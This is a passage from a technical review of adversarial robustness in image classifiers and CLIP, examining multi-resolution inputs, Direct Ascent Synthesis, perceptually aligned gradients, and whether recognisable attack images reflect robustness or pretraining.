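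They take this as a sign that the method guides the search towards natural images. But the sum of grids could produce the same slope from a gradient that contains no picture at all. Extending the four-pixel calculation to an image R pixels wide, a grid of r × r values can carry only patterns of up to r/2 waves, and it multiplies their gradient by about (R/r)². A pattern of frequency f therefore grows through all the grids with r > 2f, and its total factor is

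Σ R²/r² over r from 2f to R ≈ R²/(2f)

for frequencies well below the finest that the image can hold. The strength of the pattern is proportional to 1/f and its power to 1/f². Under plain gradient descent with equal learning rates for all grids, a gradient of pure white noise would thus give an image with a nearly natural spectrum.

The same reasoning applies to Fort and Lakshminarayanan's observation that the values in grid Pᵣ shrink roughly as 1/r. Each coarse value is a sum of (R/r)² pixel gradients. If these gradients are unrelated, the size of their sum is typically proportional to R/r, so it also falls as 1/r.

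The spectrum is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. But the spectrum can't explain the content of the pictures, because random patterns with a 1/f² spectrum look like clouds. Changing the text from Cambridge to a sailing boat changes the picture even though the optimiser stays the same, so the arrangement of the shapes must come from CLIP.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker turned the multi-resolution attack into a general way of making images, which they published in February 2025. Direct Ascent Synthesis writes the whole image, rather than a change to a photograph, as

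I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ UᵣPᵣ )

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. When all the grids are zero, the image is uniform grey.

The optimiser then changes the image to match a text better according to three CLIP models at once, one from OpenAI and two from OpenCLIP. It takes 100 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.2. At each step it averages the gradient over 32 copies of the image with different random shifts and noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the shifts reach 56 pixels in each direction, a quarter of the image's width. The method draws on a canvas of 336 × 336 pixels to leave room for the shifts, and keeps the central 224 × 224. The process takes seconds on one graphics processor and involves no training.

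Fort and Whitaker compare three versions. Optimising the pixels directly gives the familiar noise. Adding the three-model ensemble, the shifts and the noise gives some structure but no coherent picture, which appears only when the grids are added too. They state that neither the grids nor the shifts and noise are sufficient alone, but they show no image made with the grids alone. The Cambridge series also shows the grids only as the last addition.

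Some of the control comes from extra texts with positive or negative weights. CLIP matches a picture of a written word with the word's meaning, so the optimiser can raise the score by writing the prompt into the image. Fort and Whitaker discourage this by giving the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a weight of −0.3 or −0.6. Other phrases improve the rendering or prevent several images from overlapping. The person running the optimisation chooses these corrections, which also shape the picture.

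The method can also start from an image's CLIP vector instead of text. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 values and the vector has only 512, but the reconstructions keep the main objects, colours and general layout. This is good evidence that CLIP's vectors retain much more about an image than its subject.

Quality varies between runs and prompts. Fort and Whitaker report that a single CLIP model is enough and that the ensemble helps only slightly, but some CLIP models gave particularly poor pictures, and they could not find out why. They also cannot fully explain why the grids keep the search away from noise.

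D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, measured the quality of the pictures on 10,000 captions using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs (lower is better). Direct Ascent Synthesis scored 161.8 with one CLIP model and 121.6 with three, so the ensemble made more difference here than Fort and Whitaker suggest. Generators trained for the task, such as GLIDE and DALL-E, score between about 12 and 28, so pictures from Direct Ascent Synthesis can be recognisable but are still far from convincing photographs.

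D'Orazio and colleagues reached 72.5 by storing the image as a small neural network that computes the colour at each position. Its layers handle different frequencies, and the optimiser concentrates first on the layers for broad patterns, then moves towards those for fine ones. The search also has the advantage of starting from a blurred photograph with a similar caption, but a version without that start or the other uses of real photographs still scored 92.7.

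In a smaller test on 1,000 captions, removing the coarse-to-fine schedule raised the distance from 107.1 to 185.1, and stripes appeared before the layout had settled. However, two other rows in the table are probably mislabelled. They are listed as lacking both the schedule and another component, yet they score 111.3 and 119.7, much better than the row that lacks only the schedule, and the accompanying text describes them as lacking only the other component. If the labels are right, the benefit of the schedule is doubtful.

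Their comparison also shows that a better score need not mean a better picture. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, had earlier generated images from CLIP that matched their prompts in meaning. D'Orazio and colleagues describe that method as direct optimisation of the pixels. In their tests it matched the captions best of all the methods, scoring 61.4. Their own method scored only 38.6 but had about half the Fréchet distance (lower is better). They attribute the high match to overfitting, in which the optimiser raises CLIP's score at the expense of the picture.

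### Recognition by another model

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied Direct Ascent Synthesis to Gemma 3 4B, a model that processes both images and text. They optimised a grey image until it produced activity in a given layer similar to the activity produced by a word such as "Jupiter". They did this for more than 100 concepts and seven layers, then asked GPT-5 to name what each image showed.

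Given the general category as a hint, such as "animal", GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons in images drawn from the first layer. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer.

Wybitul and colleagues warn that people would not easily recognise many of the images that GPT-5 identified. Some contained written words instead of a picture of the concept. Recognition by another model is therefore a weaker test than recognition by people, and this also applies to the eight correct answers for the ImageNet pictures. The failures are also hard to interpret because, as Wybitul and colleagues point out, the optimiser may have missed a picture that the model could have supported.

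### Earlier ways to steer the search

Most of these techniques are older than the multi-resolution classifier. After OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, artists and programmers used it to guide image generators, most prominently in VQGAN-CLIP. This method raises the same kind of score between image and text, but it adjusts the internal code of a trained generator rather than the pixels. Fort and Whitaker note that its users soon found that random alterations to the image stabilised the search. Whitaker had also explored stacks of images at several resolutions in a 2022 open-source project. Direct Ascent Synthesis removes the trained generator, so the pictures' coherence must come from CLIP, the grids, the random alterations and any extra texts.

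Another approach makes a single perturbation work on many photographs. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) used it on VGG-16, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They chose one photograph as a seed, added 255 others, and looked for one perturbation that would make the classifier assign at least 80% of them to a target class. None of the photographs showed that class, and no pixel value could change by more than 10 of 255 levels.

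The optimiser follows the gradient averaged over the photographs. The parts of the gradient specific to each photograph tend to cancel, while the parts common to all the photographs remain. If the photograph-specific parts were independent, averaging over 256 photographs would reduce them to a sixteenth of their size.

At intervals, the method also feeds the pattern through the classifier's convolutional layers, keeps only the regions that cause the strongest activity, and makes them five times as strong. The magnified patterns contain shapes that people can associate with the target, such as nails, and different seeds give different versions. Akhtar and colleagues argue that this weakens the case that ordinary classifiers are misaligned with human perception.

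That conclusion is partly justified. The optimisation used no photograph of a nail, so the nail shapes must come from VGG-16's weights. But an ordinary classifier can also respond to a lot of static, so a small attack on one photograph doesn't need such shapes and usually doesn't use them.

### Which of the two drew the CIFAR-100 pictures

A picture made in this way depends on both the model, which determines which images score highly, and the optimiser, whose built-in biases determine which of those images it finds. Clear pictures are therefore poor evidence of robustness unless the method of generating them is held constant. Fort and Whitaker suggest that the ability to generate images might serve as a proxy for robustness, but they also note that small changes to the pixels fool CLIP, the model they used to make their pictures. The link that Fort and Lakshminarayanan propose between recognisable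 attacks and robustness could still hold if the same standard attack were applied to every classifier.

The CIFAR-100 pictures were made with the same plain optimisation steps on every network, without coarse grids, so the difference in the results seems to come from the classifier. However, the multi-resolution classifier builds the shifts, the noise and the four resolutions into its input. The same aids helped produce a picture of Cambridge from an ordinary CLIP model, where they were part of the attack.

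The four-pixel example can illustrate this as well. Let Dᵣ be the operation that shrinks the image to r values by averaging and enlarges it again, and let hᵣ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the resulting copy. The gradient at the original pixels is then

g = Σᵣ Dᵣᵀhᵣ

The one-value copy contributes only a term that is constant over all four pixels, and the two-value copy only a term that is constant over each pair. If hᵣ were the same for every copy, the sum would multiply a uniform pattern by 3, the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) by 2, and an alternating pattern by 1. This favours coarse patterns less strongly than the multi-resolution perturbation does, where the factors are 7, 3 and 1. An attacker who takes plain pixel steps gets this preference automatically.

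Unlike the optimiser's grids, these smooth terms depend on training. If the network had learned to ignore its coarse copies, hᵣ would be 0 for them and the terms would vanish. Smoothness alone would produce coloured blobs rather than apples, so the shapes must come from the learned weights. It is less clear that these weights contain better shapes than the brittle network's weights do, because the input may only make similar shapes easier for gradient descent to find.

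The comparison with the brittle network can't show whether the features came from the finetuning or were already there, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan do not say whether they used the same noise and shifts when drawing with that network. In the Cambridge series, noise and shifts alone were enough to make buildings appear. A fairer comparison would draw from the brittle ResNet152 with noise, shifts and coarse grids in the optimiser. If apples appeared, the ordinary network must already have contained the necessary features, and the new input would mainly have made them accessible to plain gradient steps. If the result were still static, the finetuning would be the more likely source of the features. The results with the seven ImageNet classifiers make the first outcome plausible, but those classifiers were used as an ensemble and on much larger images. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report no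 such test on a CIFAR-100 network.

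## The same effect in other robust classifiers

Other researchers had obtained recognisable pictures from plain gradient steps before Fort and Lakshminarayanan. They reported the effect in 2018 in adversarially trained networks, and later work named it "perceptually aligned gradients". None of the classifiers in this section takes several resolutions of an image as input, so the effect does not require that design.

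### Adversarially trained networks

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training under an L-infinity bound or an L2 bound, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The input gradients of the ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping.

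Tsipras and colleagues then attacked test images, allowing much larger changes than the networks had met in training. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity bound rose from 4/255 in training to about 32/255 for the pictures, and the L2 bound from 0.314 to 4.7. The attacks had no target class and only raised the loss for the correct class, yet the results often looked like examples of another class. Attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original images. The evidence consists of figures in the paper, and Tsipras and colleagues call their experiments "only exploratory". They also credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with showing earlier that, after training that penalised large input gradients, targeted attacks on digits and letters produced images that resembled the target class.

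In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) changed the pixels of one photograph until it produced nearly the same activity as a second photograph in the layer before the logits. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result still looked like the first photograph. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it looked like the second, even when they started from random noise or the second photograph showed something outside the training classes. Raising the activity of a single unit in this layer also produced recognisable features, so an attack doesn't have to target a class score to produce them.

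Engstrom and colleagues judged these images by eye and also measured how closely the activity could match when the change was kept small. A small change was enough for the ordinary network, but the adversarially trained one needed changes far larger than those used in its training.

### Scoring the pictures

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to generate images and scored them numerically. They trained ResNet-50s adversarially on CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet and ImageNet. The L2 bound for CIFAR-10 was 0.5, or about two brightness levels for each of the 3,072 values if the change is spread evenly.

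To draw a class, Santurkar and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to its training photographs, took a random sample as a starting image, and ran projected gradient descent towards the class. On CIFAR-10 they used 60 steps of length 0.5 and kept the result within a distance of 30 from the starting image. This limit hardly restricts the picture, since every possible CIFAR image lies within 27.7 of a uniform grey square. The starting images are blurry patches, but they already have the typical colours and rough layout of the class, unlike the plain grey starting image used for the CIFAR-100 gallery. Santurkar and colleagues also turned photographs of one class into another, without starting from the target class's typical colours and layout.

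They measured quality with the Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier is confident about each image and finds many different classes across the set. On CIFAR-10 the pictures scored 7.5, compared with 8.4 and 9.22 for two purpose-built generators and 11.2 for the training photographs. On ImageNet the pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. BigGAN did better on the Fréchet inception distance, for which lower is better, with 7.4 compared with 36.0 for the classifier's pictures.

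Santurkar and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that their pictures are adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. Such pictures can make the scoring classifier very confident without looking very realistic, so the high Inception Score is poor evidence that people would recognise them. The samples in the paper's figures are better evidence because they were chosen at random, though no independent viewers labelled them.

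Adversarial training doesn't guarantee sensible features. For example, a network trained under an L-infinity bound to tell horses from zebras seems to have associated horses with blue sky, and turning zebras into horses did not work as expected. With only two classes, the background can be a reliable clue, and small changes to the pixels can't remove a blue sky.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether the effect needs adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which replaces a network f by its average prediction over noisy copies of the image:

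f̂(x) = E[ f(x + ε) ], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The average changes only gradually as the image changes. With enough samples, one can guarantee that no change below a certain Euclidean length will alter the predicted class.

The network was a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs. At each step of the attack, Kaur and colleagues averaged the gradient of the target class's logit over 20 noisy copies of the image, with σ = 0.5. They limited the total change to a length of 40 and chose the starting photographs and target classes at random. The resulting pictures resembled their target classes, while attacks on an ordinary network produced grainy versions of the starting photographs. With σ = 1 the attack tended to produce one whole object, and with σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object over the image. Some pictures lacked overall coherence, such as a solar dish made of several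 overlapping dishes. Kaur and colleagues judged all these results by eye.

The result makes it unlikely that the pictures are peculiar to adversarial training. It doesn't show whether they come from the network or the search, because smoothing adds noise to both the training and the attack, and the comparison with the ordinary network removes both sources of noise at once. In the Cambridge series, adding noise to an attack on an ordinary CLIP model gave only a hint of structure, so training on noisy images probably matters here too. It is also hard to separate the effects of the network and the search for the multi-resolution classifier.

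### Pictures with little robustness

If recognisable pictures reliably indicated robustness, weakly robust networks should not produce them. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Aggarwal, Sinha et al., 2020) trained one network design on CIFAR-10 with four different L-infinity bounds and measured accuracy under a 10-step projected gradient descent attack.

| Bound in training | Untouched images | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
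|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary training) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The attacks used to make the pictures allowed changes of up to 32/255 and took 50 steps, again without a chosen target. Attacks on the adversarially trained networks, even those trained with small bounds, often produced images that resembled another class, such as cats that looked like dogs and trucks that looked like cars. Attacks on the ordinary network produced noise.

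The network trained at 1/255 has very little robustness at the usual bound, and would probably have less under AutoAttack. Someone who saw only its pictures could easily overestimate its robustness. It still classifies about a third of the images correctly at 4/255, where an ordinarily trained network classifies almost none correctly. A little adversarial training may be enough to change the gradients without protecting against larger attacks.

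Joint energy-based models are another example. They use a classifier's logits z_y(x) to define the joint probability of an image x and a class y, p(x, y) ∝ exp(z_y(x)). The network is trained both to classify images and to give real images a high probability, so it can also generate images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a model had a robust accuracy of 7.28% on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent, compared with 55.08% after standard adversarial training.

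Jiang and colleagues also write that adversarial training "lacks generative ability". They seem to contradict Santurkar and colleagues because the two papers apply different standards. A picture can be recognisable as a dog and still be a poor sample for image generation. Jiang and colleagues' method trains one network for classification, robustness and generation together. It reached 35.63% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, well below the best model on RobustBench.

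### A purifier in front of an ordinary classifier

*Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* (Blau, Kawar and colleagues, 2022) places a diffusion model in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, whose weights stay unchanged. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To purify an attacked image, the defence adds noise, which drowns out the attack, and the diffusion model then removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier.

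The strongest attack tested takes gradients through the whole system and averages them over the purifier's random noise. Under this attack, the system classified 51.05% of the images correctly at 8/255. An appendix gives 61.54% on the first 1,000 test images, so the exact figure is uncertain.

The evidence for aligned gradients is weak. Blau and colleagues show the attack patterns for five images, under an L2 bound of 1. The patterns have no visible meaning without the purifier. They concentrate on the object when it is used, but a pattern that covers a horse, for example, is still far from a picture of the target class.

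The experiment uses the same classifier in both cases, so the difference in structure must come from the purifier, which was trained to model CIFAR-10 images. An attack on a whole system can therefore have visible structure even if the classifier's own features have not changed. The multi-resolution classifier also processes images before they reach the network, but it does so with a fixed set of operations that are not learned from data.

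### Training for aligned gradients directly

All of these studies made a classifier more robust and then looked at its gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the order. They trained classifiers to have aligned gradients, without any attacked images, and then measured robustness. Their loss adds a second term to the usual cross-entropy:

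L = L_CE + λ Σₜ [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓzₜ(x), g(x, t) ) ]

Here ∇ₓzₜ(x) is the gradient of the logit for class t, and g(x, t) is the direction in which the image should change to look more like that class. The cosine compares the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths. λ sets how much the alignment counts.

Nobody knows the correct g(x, t), so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three of them point from the image x towards a representative r of class t, so that g = r − x. The representative is either one arbitrary training image of the class, the mean of all its training images, or the image of that class closest to x. The fourth comes from a diffusion model. Such a model estimates the score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable, and Bayes' rule turns two scores into the direction they need:

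∇ log p(t | x) = ∇ log p(x | t) − ∇ log p(x)

Subtracting the score for images in general from the score for images of class t gives the change that makes the class more likely. Ganz and colleagues computed this difference at medium noise levels, because it nearly vanishes at low noise and depends little on the particular image at high noise.

They tested the classifiers with AutoAttack, using an L2 bound of 0.5 and an L-infinity bound of 8/255. The table shows their results for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. On CIFAR-100 they aligned the gradients for only ten random classes at each training step, to save computation.

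| Training | CIFAR-10, untouched | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | CIFAR-100, untouched | CIFAR-100, L2 | CIFAR-100, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 74.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned to one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% | – | – | – |
| Aligned to class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% | 58.89% | 19.94% | 2.78% |
| Aligned to nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% | – | – | – |
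| Aligned to diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% | 55.94% | 29.25% | 8.24% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% | 58.05% | 30.51% | 8.03% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% | 52.92% | 26.31% | 14.63% |

With diffusion scores, the network comes close to the robustness of L2 adversarial training without training on attacked images. On STL, which has larger images but only 5,000 for training, its robust accuracy was 43.53% under an L-infinity bound of 4/255, against 28.30% for adversarial training. Raising λ made the pictures clearer and the network more robust. Adding the alignment term to an existing form of adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78%.

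The same paper contains a counterexample, in which gradients look better to a person but a standard attack still succeeds almost every time. Ganz and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a vision transformer. They report that the three simple substitutes gave it more aligned gradients than ordinary training did, but its robust accuracy was between 0.15% and 0.21% at 8/255 and about 14% to 15% under the L2 attack. With diffusion scores, the same transformer reached 22.1% and 61.02% respectively.

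If the extra term makes the gradient of a logit point towards r at every image, the logit must rise as the image gets closer to r. The classifier would then compare an image with one template for each class, at least when r is fixed. This follows from the formula, but Ganz and colleagues don't make this argument. Such a classifier changes its scores slowly and smoothly, which could protect it whether or not the template means anything to people. Training towards equally smooth but meaningless templates would show how much of the robustness comes from the templates' recognisable content.

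Their test for alignment was also visual, because they knew of no numerical measure. They ran large targeted attacks and looked at whether the changes suited the target class. The robustness figures are therefore much more reliable than the claim about how well aligned each network was.

Diffusion models can also make classifiers more robust in other ways. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) aligns a classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model and also trains the classifier on generated images. This combination improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

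### Robust classifiers as guides for image generators

Aligned gradients are useful for steering image generators. In classifier guidance, a diffusion model removes noise step by step, and at each step the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the wanted class moves the image towards that class. An ordinary classifier's gradient may move it towards an adversarial pattern instead.

In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) trained a classifier on ImageNet images with varying amounts of noise and added an adversarial attack to each noisy image. They stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, because a full attack on a very noisy image would have been too strong for the network early in training. The Fréchet distance of the generated images, where lower is better, was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with guidance from an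 ordinary classifier and 2.85 with guidance from the robust one. The ordinary classifier was therefore enough to produce most of the improvement. The variety of the images fell slightly.

Kawar and colleagues also showed people pairs of images made with the same class and random seed, one from each guide, and the viewers clearly preferred the robust classifier's images. This is stronger evidence than the distance, since the network used to compute the distance may respond to adversarial patterns. But the diffusion model produces most of each image, so the survey is weak evidence of what the classifier could produce alone.

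*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses a robust classifier to correct the errors of a flow model, which turns noise into an image by following a learned path. The classifier learns to tell intermediate images on the flow model's path from those on a path traced backwards from real photographs. Its gradient then moves a generated image towards the real path. On CIFAR-10, one correction lowered the Fréchet distance from 4.34 to 3.57. Without adversarial training, the gradients were unstable and further corrections did not help consistently.

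A model trained directly to estimate scores did slightly better, at 3.45 with one correction, so the robust classifier is useful but not essential. Its two classes aren't objects that a person could name, so the result is more about the stability of the gradients than how they look. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) instead addresses how to guide a diffusion model with a classifier trained without robust training.

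### Cause and correlation

Several of these comparisons are controlled experiments. Tsipras and colleagues, for example, trained the same network design with and without attacked images and changed nothing else, so adversarial training must have caused the difference in the pictures. But robustness itself may not have caused it, because adversarial training also makes predictions change more smoothly, alters which features a network relies on and usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary photographs. One of these changes could have produced both the pictures and the robustness.

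Robustness alone may not produce the pictures, because increasing it does not always improve the alignment of a classifier's gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured this alignment by comparing classifiers' input gradients with separately estimated scores, using LPIPS, a learned measure of how similar two images look to people. On CIFAR-10, for three kinds of robust training, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. The most robust networks on a small-image version of ImageNet also lost both accuracy and alignment. This pattern would explain why a very robust network can produce less clear pictures than a less robust one, as in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's comparison with the network of Wang and colleagues, though that comparison can't confirm it.

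Comparisons between separately built models are weaker still, because the models differ in design, data and training at once. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using joint energy-based models. It keeps the network design fixed, varies the balance between learning to classify images and learning to model them, and finds the best match with humans between the two extremes. Changing one factor at a time in the multi-resolution classifier would be more informative than comparing it with another separately built network.

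All of these conclusions are limited by how researchers judge the pictures. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that claims about robust vision models and human perception rested mostly on visualisations. A picture that resembles a dog shows that the network responds to dog-like features, but it doesn't show that the network classifies images as people do.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested directly whether leading robust ImageNet classifiers sort images as people do. It used a gradient-free search to find BigGAN images that two classifiers confidently assigned to different classes. People labelled these images consistently, but most individual classifiers matched their labels no more often than chance. Part of the low agreement comes from the design, because two classifiers that disagree can't both match the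 human label. But a classifier with human-like category boundaries should have matched it in most of its pairings with other classifiers.

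## Whether the effect survives without pretraining

All the CIFAR-100 pictures that Fort and Lakshminarayanan published come from a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained one network from scratch, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and reported how well it resists attacks but showed no pictures from it. Nobody appears to have published pictures from a multi-resolution CIFAR-100 classifier trained from scratch, so it is unknown whether the effect depends on pretraining.

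The paper's wording makes this gap easy to miss. Fort and Lakshminarayanan write that their classifier learned from the CIFAR training set alone, without "extra data of any kind", and their abstract makes a similar claim about the network pretrained on ImageNet. They evidently mean that they added no images during finetuning. The network had already learned from over a million labelled ImageNet photographs, more than twenty times the number in the CIFAR-100 training set.

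Later work on the classifier does not settle whether the effect survives without pretraining. The abstract of the workshop version, also by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, describes the same approach and mentions no run without pretraining. In the 2025 note, Fort used the ResNet152 from the original paper. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) also used ImageNet-pretrained ResNet152s, finetuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (a corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*).

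The network in Jabary's replication also started from ImageNet weights, and only the linear predictors on its intermediate layers were reinitialised for each experiment. The ETH-DISCO model card lists both CIFAR datasets but not the starting weights. Its 16 epochs of training are plausible for finetuning but very short for training from scratch, for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan used 500.

### The ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10

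Fort and Lakshminarayanan mostly finetuned existing networks because this was easier and faster. They added the ResNet18 to show that their results did not simply come from massive pretraining. Its training recipe is quite different from the one for finetuning.

1. Take a standard ResNet18, a network with 18 layers, give it the 12-channel multi-resolution input and ten outputs, and start all its weights at random.
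2. Switch off batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network according to the other images in the batch. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted to keep its effects apart from those of their own method.
3. Blend each training image with another one, a technique called mixup. Keep the same pairs for 20 epochs at a time, but draw new mixing proportions every 5 epochs.
4. Train for 380 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻³ and another 120 at 10⁻⁴, in batches of 512 images.
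5. Average the weights from the last three epochs.
6. Train a linear predictor on every layer for two epochs, and combine the predictions with CrossMax.

The researchers call these settings arbitrary and did not search for better ones. The table compares the finished self-ensemble with a pretrained one on the same dataset, under attacks within the usual bound of 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 self-ensemble | Untouched images | Adversarial accuracy | After the first attack | After the second attack |
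|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 from scratch | 76.94% | 64.06% | 51.56% | 44.53% |
| ResNet152 with ImageNet weights | 87.14% | 53.12% | 50.00% | 43.75% |

The two attacks are versions of projected gradient descent with different losses, and the second follows the first. Fort and Lakshminarayanan define adversarial accuracy as the share of images that the network labels correctly when their attacked versions are fed back into it. The network draws new random noise each time, so an attack that worked once may fail the next. This would explain why the adversarial accuracy is higher than the other two figures, which are stricter.

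The network trained from scratch is about ten percentage points less accurate on unmodified images but does at least as well under attack. In the last column the two networks differ by 0.78 points, which is one image in a sample of 128. The paper's table gives a sample of 1,024 images for the ResNet18, but its caption gives 128, and all three attack figures for that network are exact multiples of 1/128. If the smaller number is right, the sampling error is about four points.

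These figures suggest that the reported resistance to attacks does not depend on pretraining. They are weaker evidence about the pictures, which apparently came from the multi-resolution network without the self-ensemble. Fort and Lakshminarayanan give no figures for the ResNet18 without its self-ensemble. For the pretrained ResNet152, accuracy after the second attack was 21.88% without the self-ensemble and 43.75% with it, so the self-ensemble accounts for about half of that network's reported resistance.

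The published adaptive attacks, which target the weaknesses of one particular defence, do not settle how robust the ResNet18 is. Zhang and colleagues reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 11%, but only on finetuned networks. In a smaller test, *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, Jordan trained ten new models and combined them with CrossMax. Their joint accuracy was about 78% when the attack targeted CrossMax, but only 2% when it targeted a standard ensemble of the same models. The description names no dataset and does not mention multi-resolution input, so the test concerns the combining rule more than the ResNet18. But the ResNet18 relies on the same rule, so its figures are probably too high as well.

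### What mixup might contribute

Mixup replaces an image X by a blend with a second image X′:

Xₚ = (1 − p)X + pX′, with p between 0 and ½

Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that mixup made the network trained from scratch more robust, but that finetuning did not need it. In their mixup, the first image always makes up at least half of the blend. They also say that mixup does not help without the multi-resolution input, but they give no figures for that comparison.

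Mixup might also affect the pictures. In its usual form it blends the labels in the same proportions as the images, which teaches the network to change its output gradually from one image to the other. Suppose fₜ is the probability that the network assigns to class t, and that it changes in a straight line along the blend. Differentiating with respect to p gives

(X′ − X) · ∇ₓfₜ(Xₚ) = fₜ(X′) − fₜ(X)

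If X′ shows an apple, X shows something else, and the network labels both correctly, the right-hand side is close to 1 for the class "apple". The gradient must then point at least partly from X towards X′. Ganz and colleagues imposed a stronger version of this condition by training the whole gradient to point towards an image of the target class.

Mixup imposes a much weaker condition. It fixes only one component of a gradient with 3,072 entries, and the rest may still be noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan do not make this argument, and they give the formula only for the images, so they may have treated the labels differently. But if attacks on a network trained with mixup did produce recognisable pictures, the multi-resolution input would not necessarily be the cause.

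### What a small learning rate preserves

The finetuned network needed a small learning rate to resist attacks, with the best results at about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The network trained from scratch spent most of its training at a rate thirty times higher. The method therefore doesn't always require a small learning rate, at least for the resistance that Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured. A small rate may matter in finetuning because it preserves what the network learned in pretraining.

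A rough calculation, not from their paper, shows how much the learning rate could matter. They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. Three epochs with batches of 512 images take about 294 steps. A typical starting weight in a layer with 256 input channels and 3 × 3 filters is about 0.03.

| Learning rate | Total movement if the steps point in random directions | Total movement if all steps point the same way |
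|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0006 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.017 | 0.29 |

At the lower learning rate, a weight moves by between 2% and a third of its typical size. At the higher rate, it moves by at least half its size and possibly by ten times as much, which could erase most of what the network learned from ImageNet. These estimates use the batch size from the run from scratch, since the paper gives none for finetuning, but a different batch size would affect the estimates for both rates equally.

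The new first layer starts from random weights and changes slowly at a small learning rate, so the later layers receive inputs quite unlike those they were trained on. The ImageNet features therefore cannot carry over intact, though the later layers may still be a much better starting point than random weights.

Attacking networks finetuned at different learning rates would help show whether the effect depends on pretraining. If the attacks produced noise instead of recognisable pictures at learning rates that overwrite the ImageNet weights, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed high, then pretrained features probably contribute to the effect.

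### Classifiers that learned from CIFAR alone

Other kinds of classifier can produce recognisable features without ImageNet. Ganz and colleagues made large targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and the changes to the images contained features of the target class. The same attacks on an ordinary ResNet-18 did not produce such features. The adversarial training they describe uses only the training images and attacked versions of them.

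The CIFAR-10 pictures by Santurkar and colleagues also came from an adversarially trained network. The network's weights did not have to supply everything in the pictures, because the starting images already contained some information from CIFAR-10 photographs. That information did not come from ImageNet, so the pictures are still evidence that ImageNet is unnecessary.

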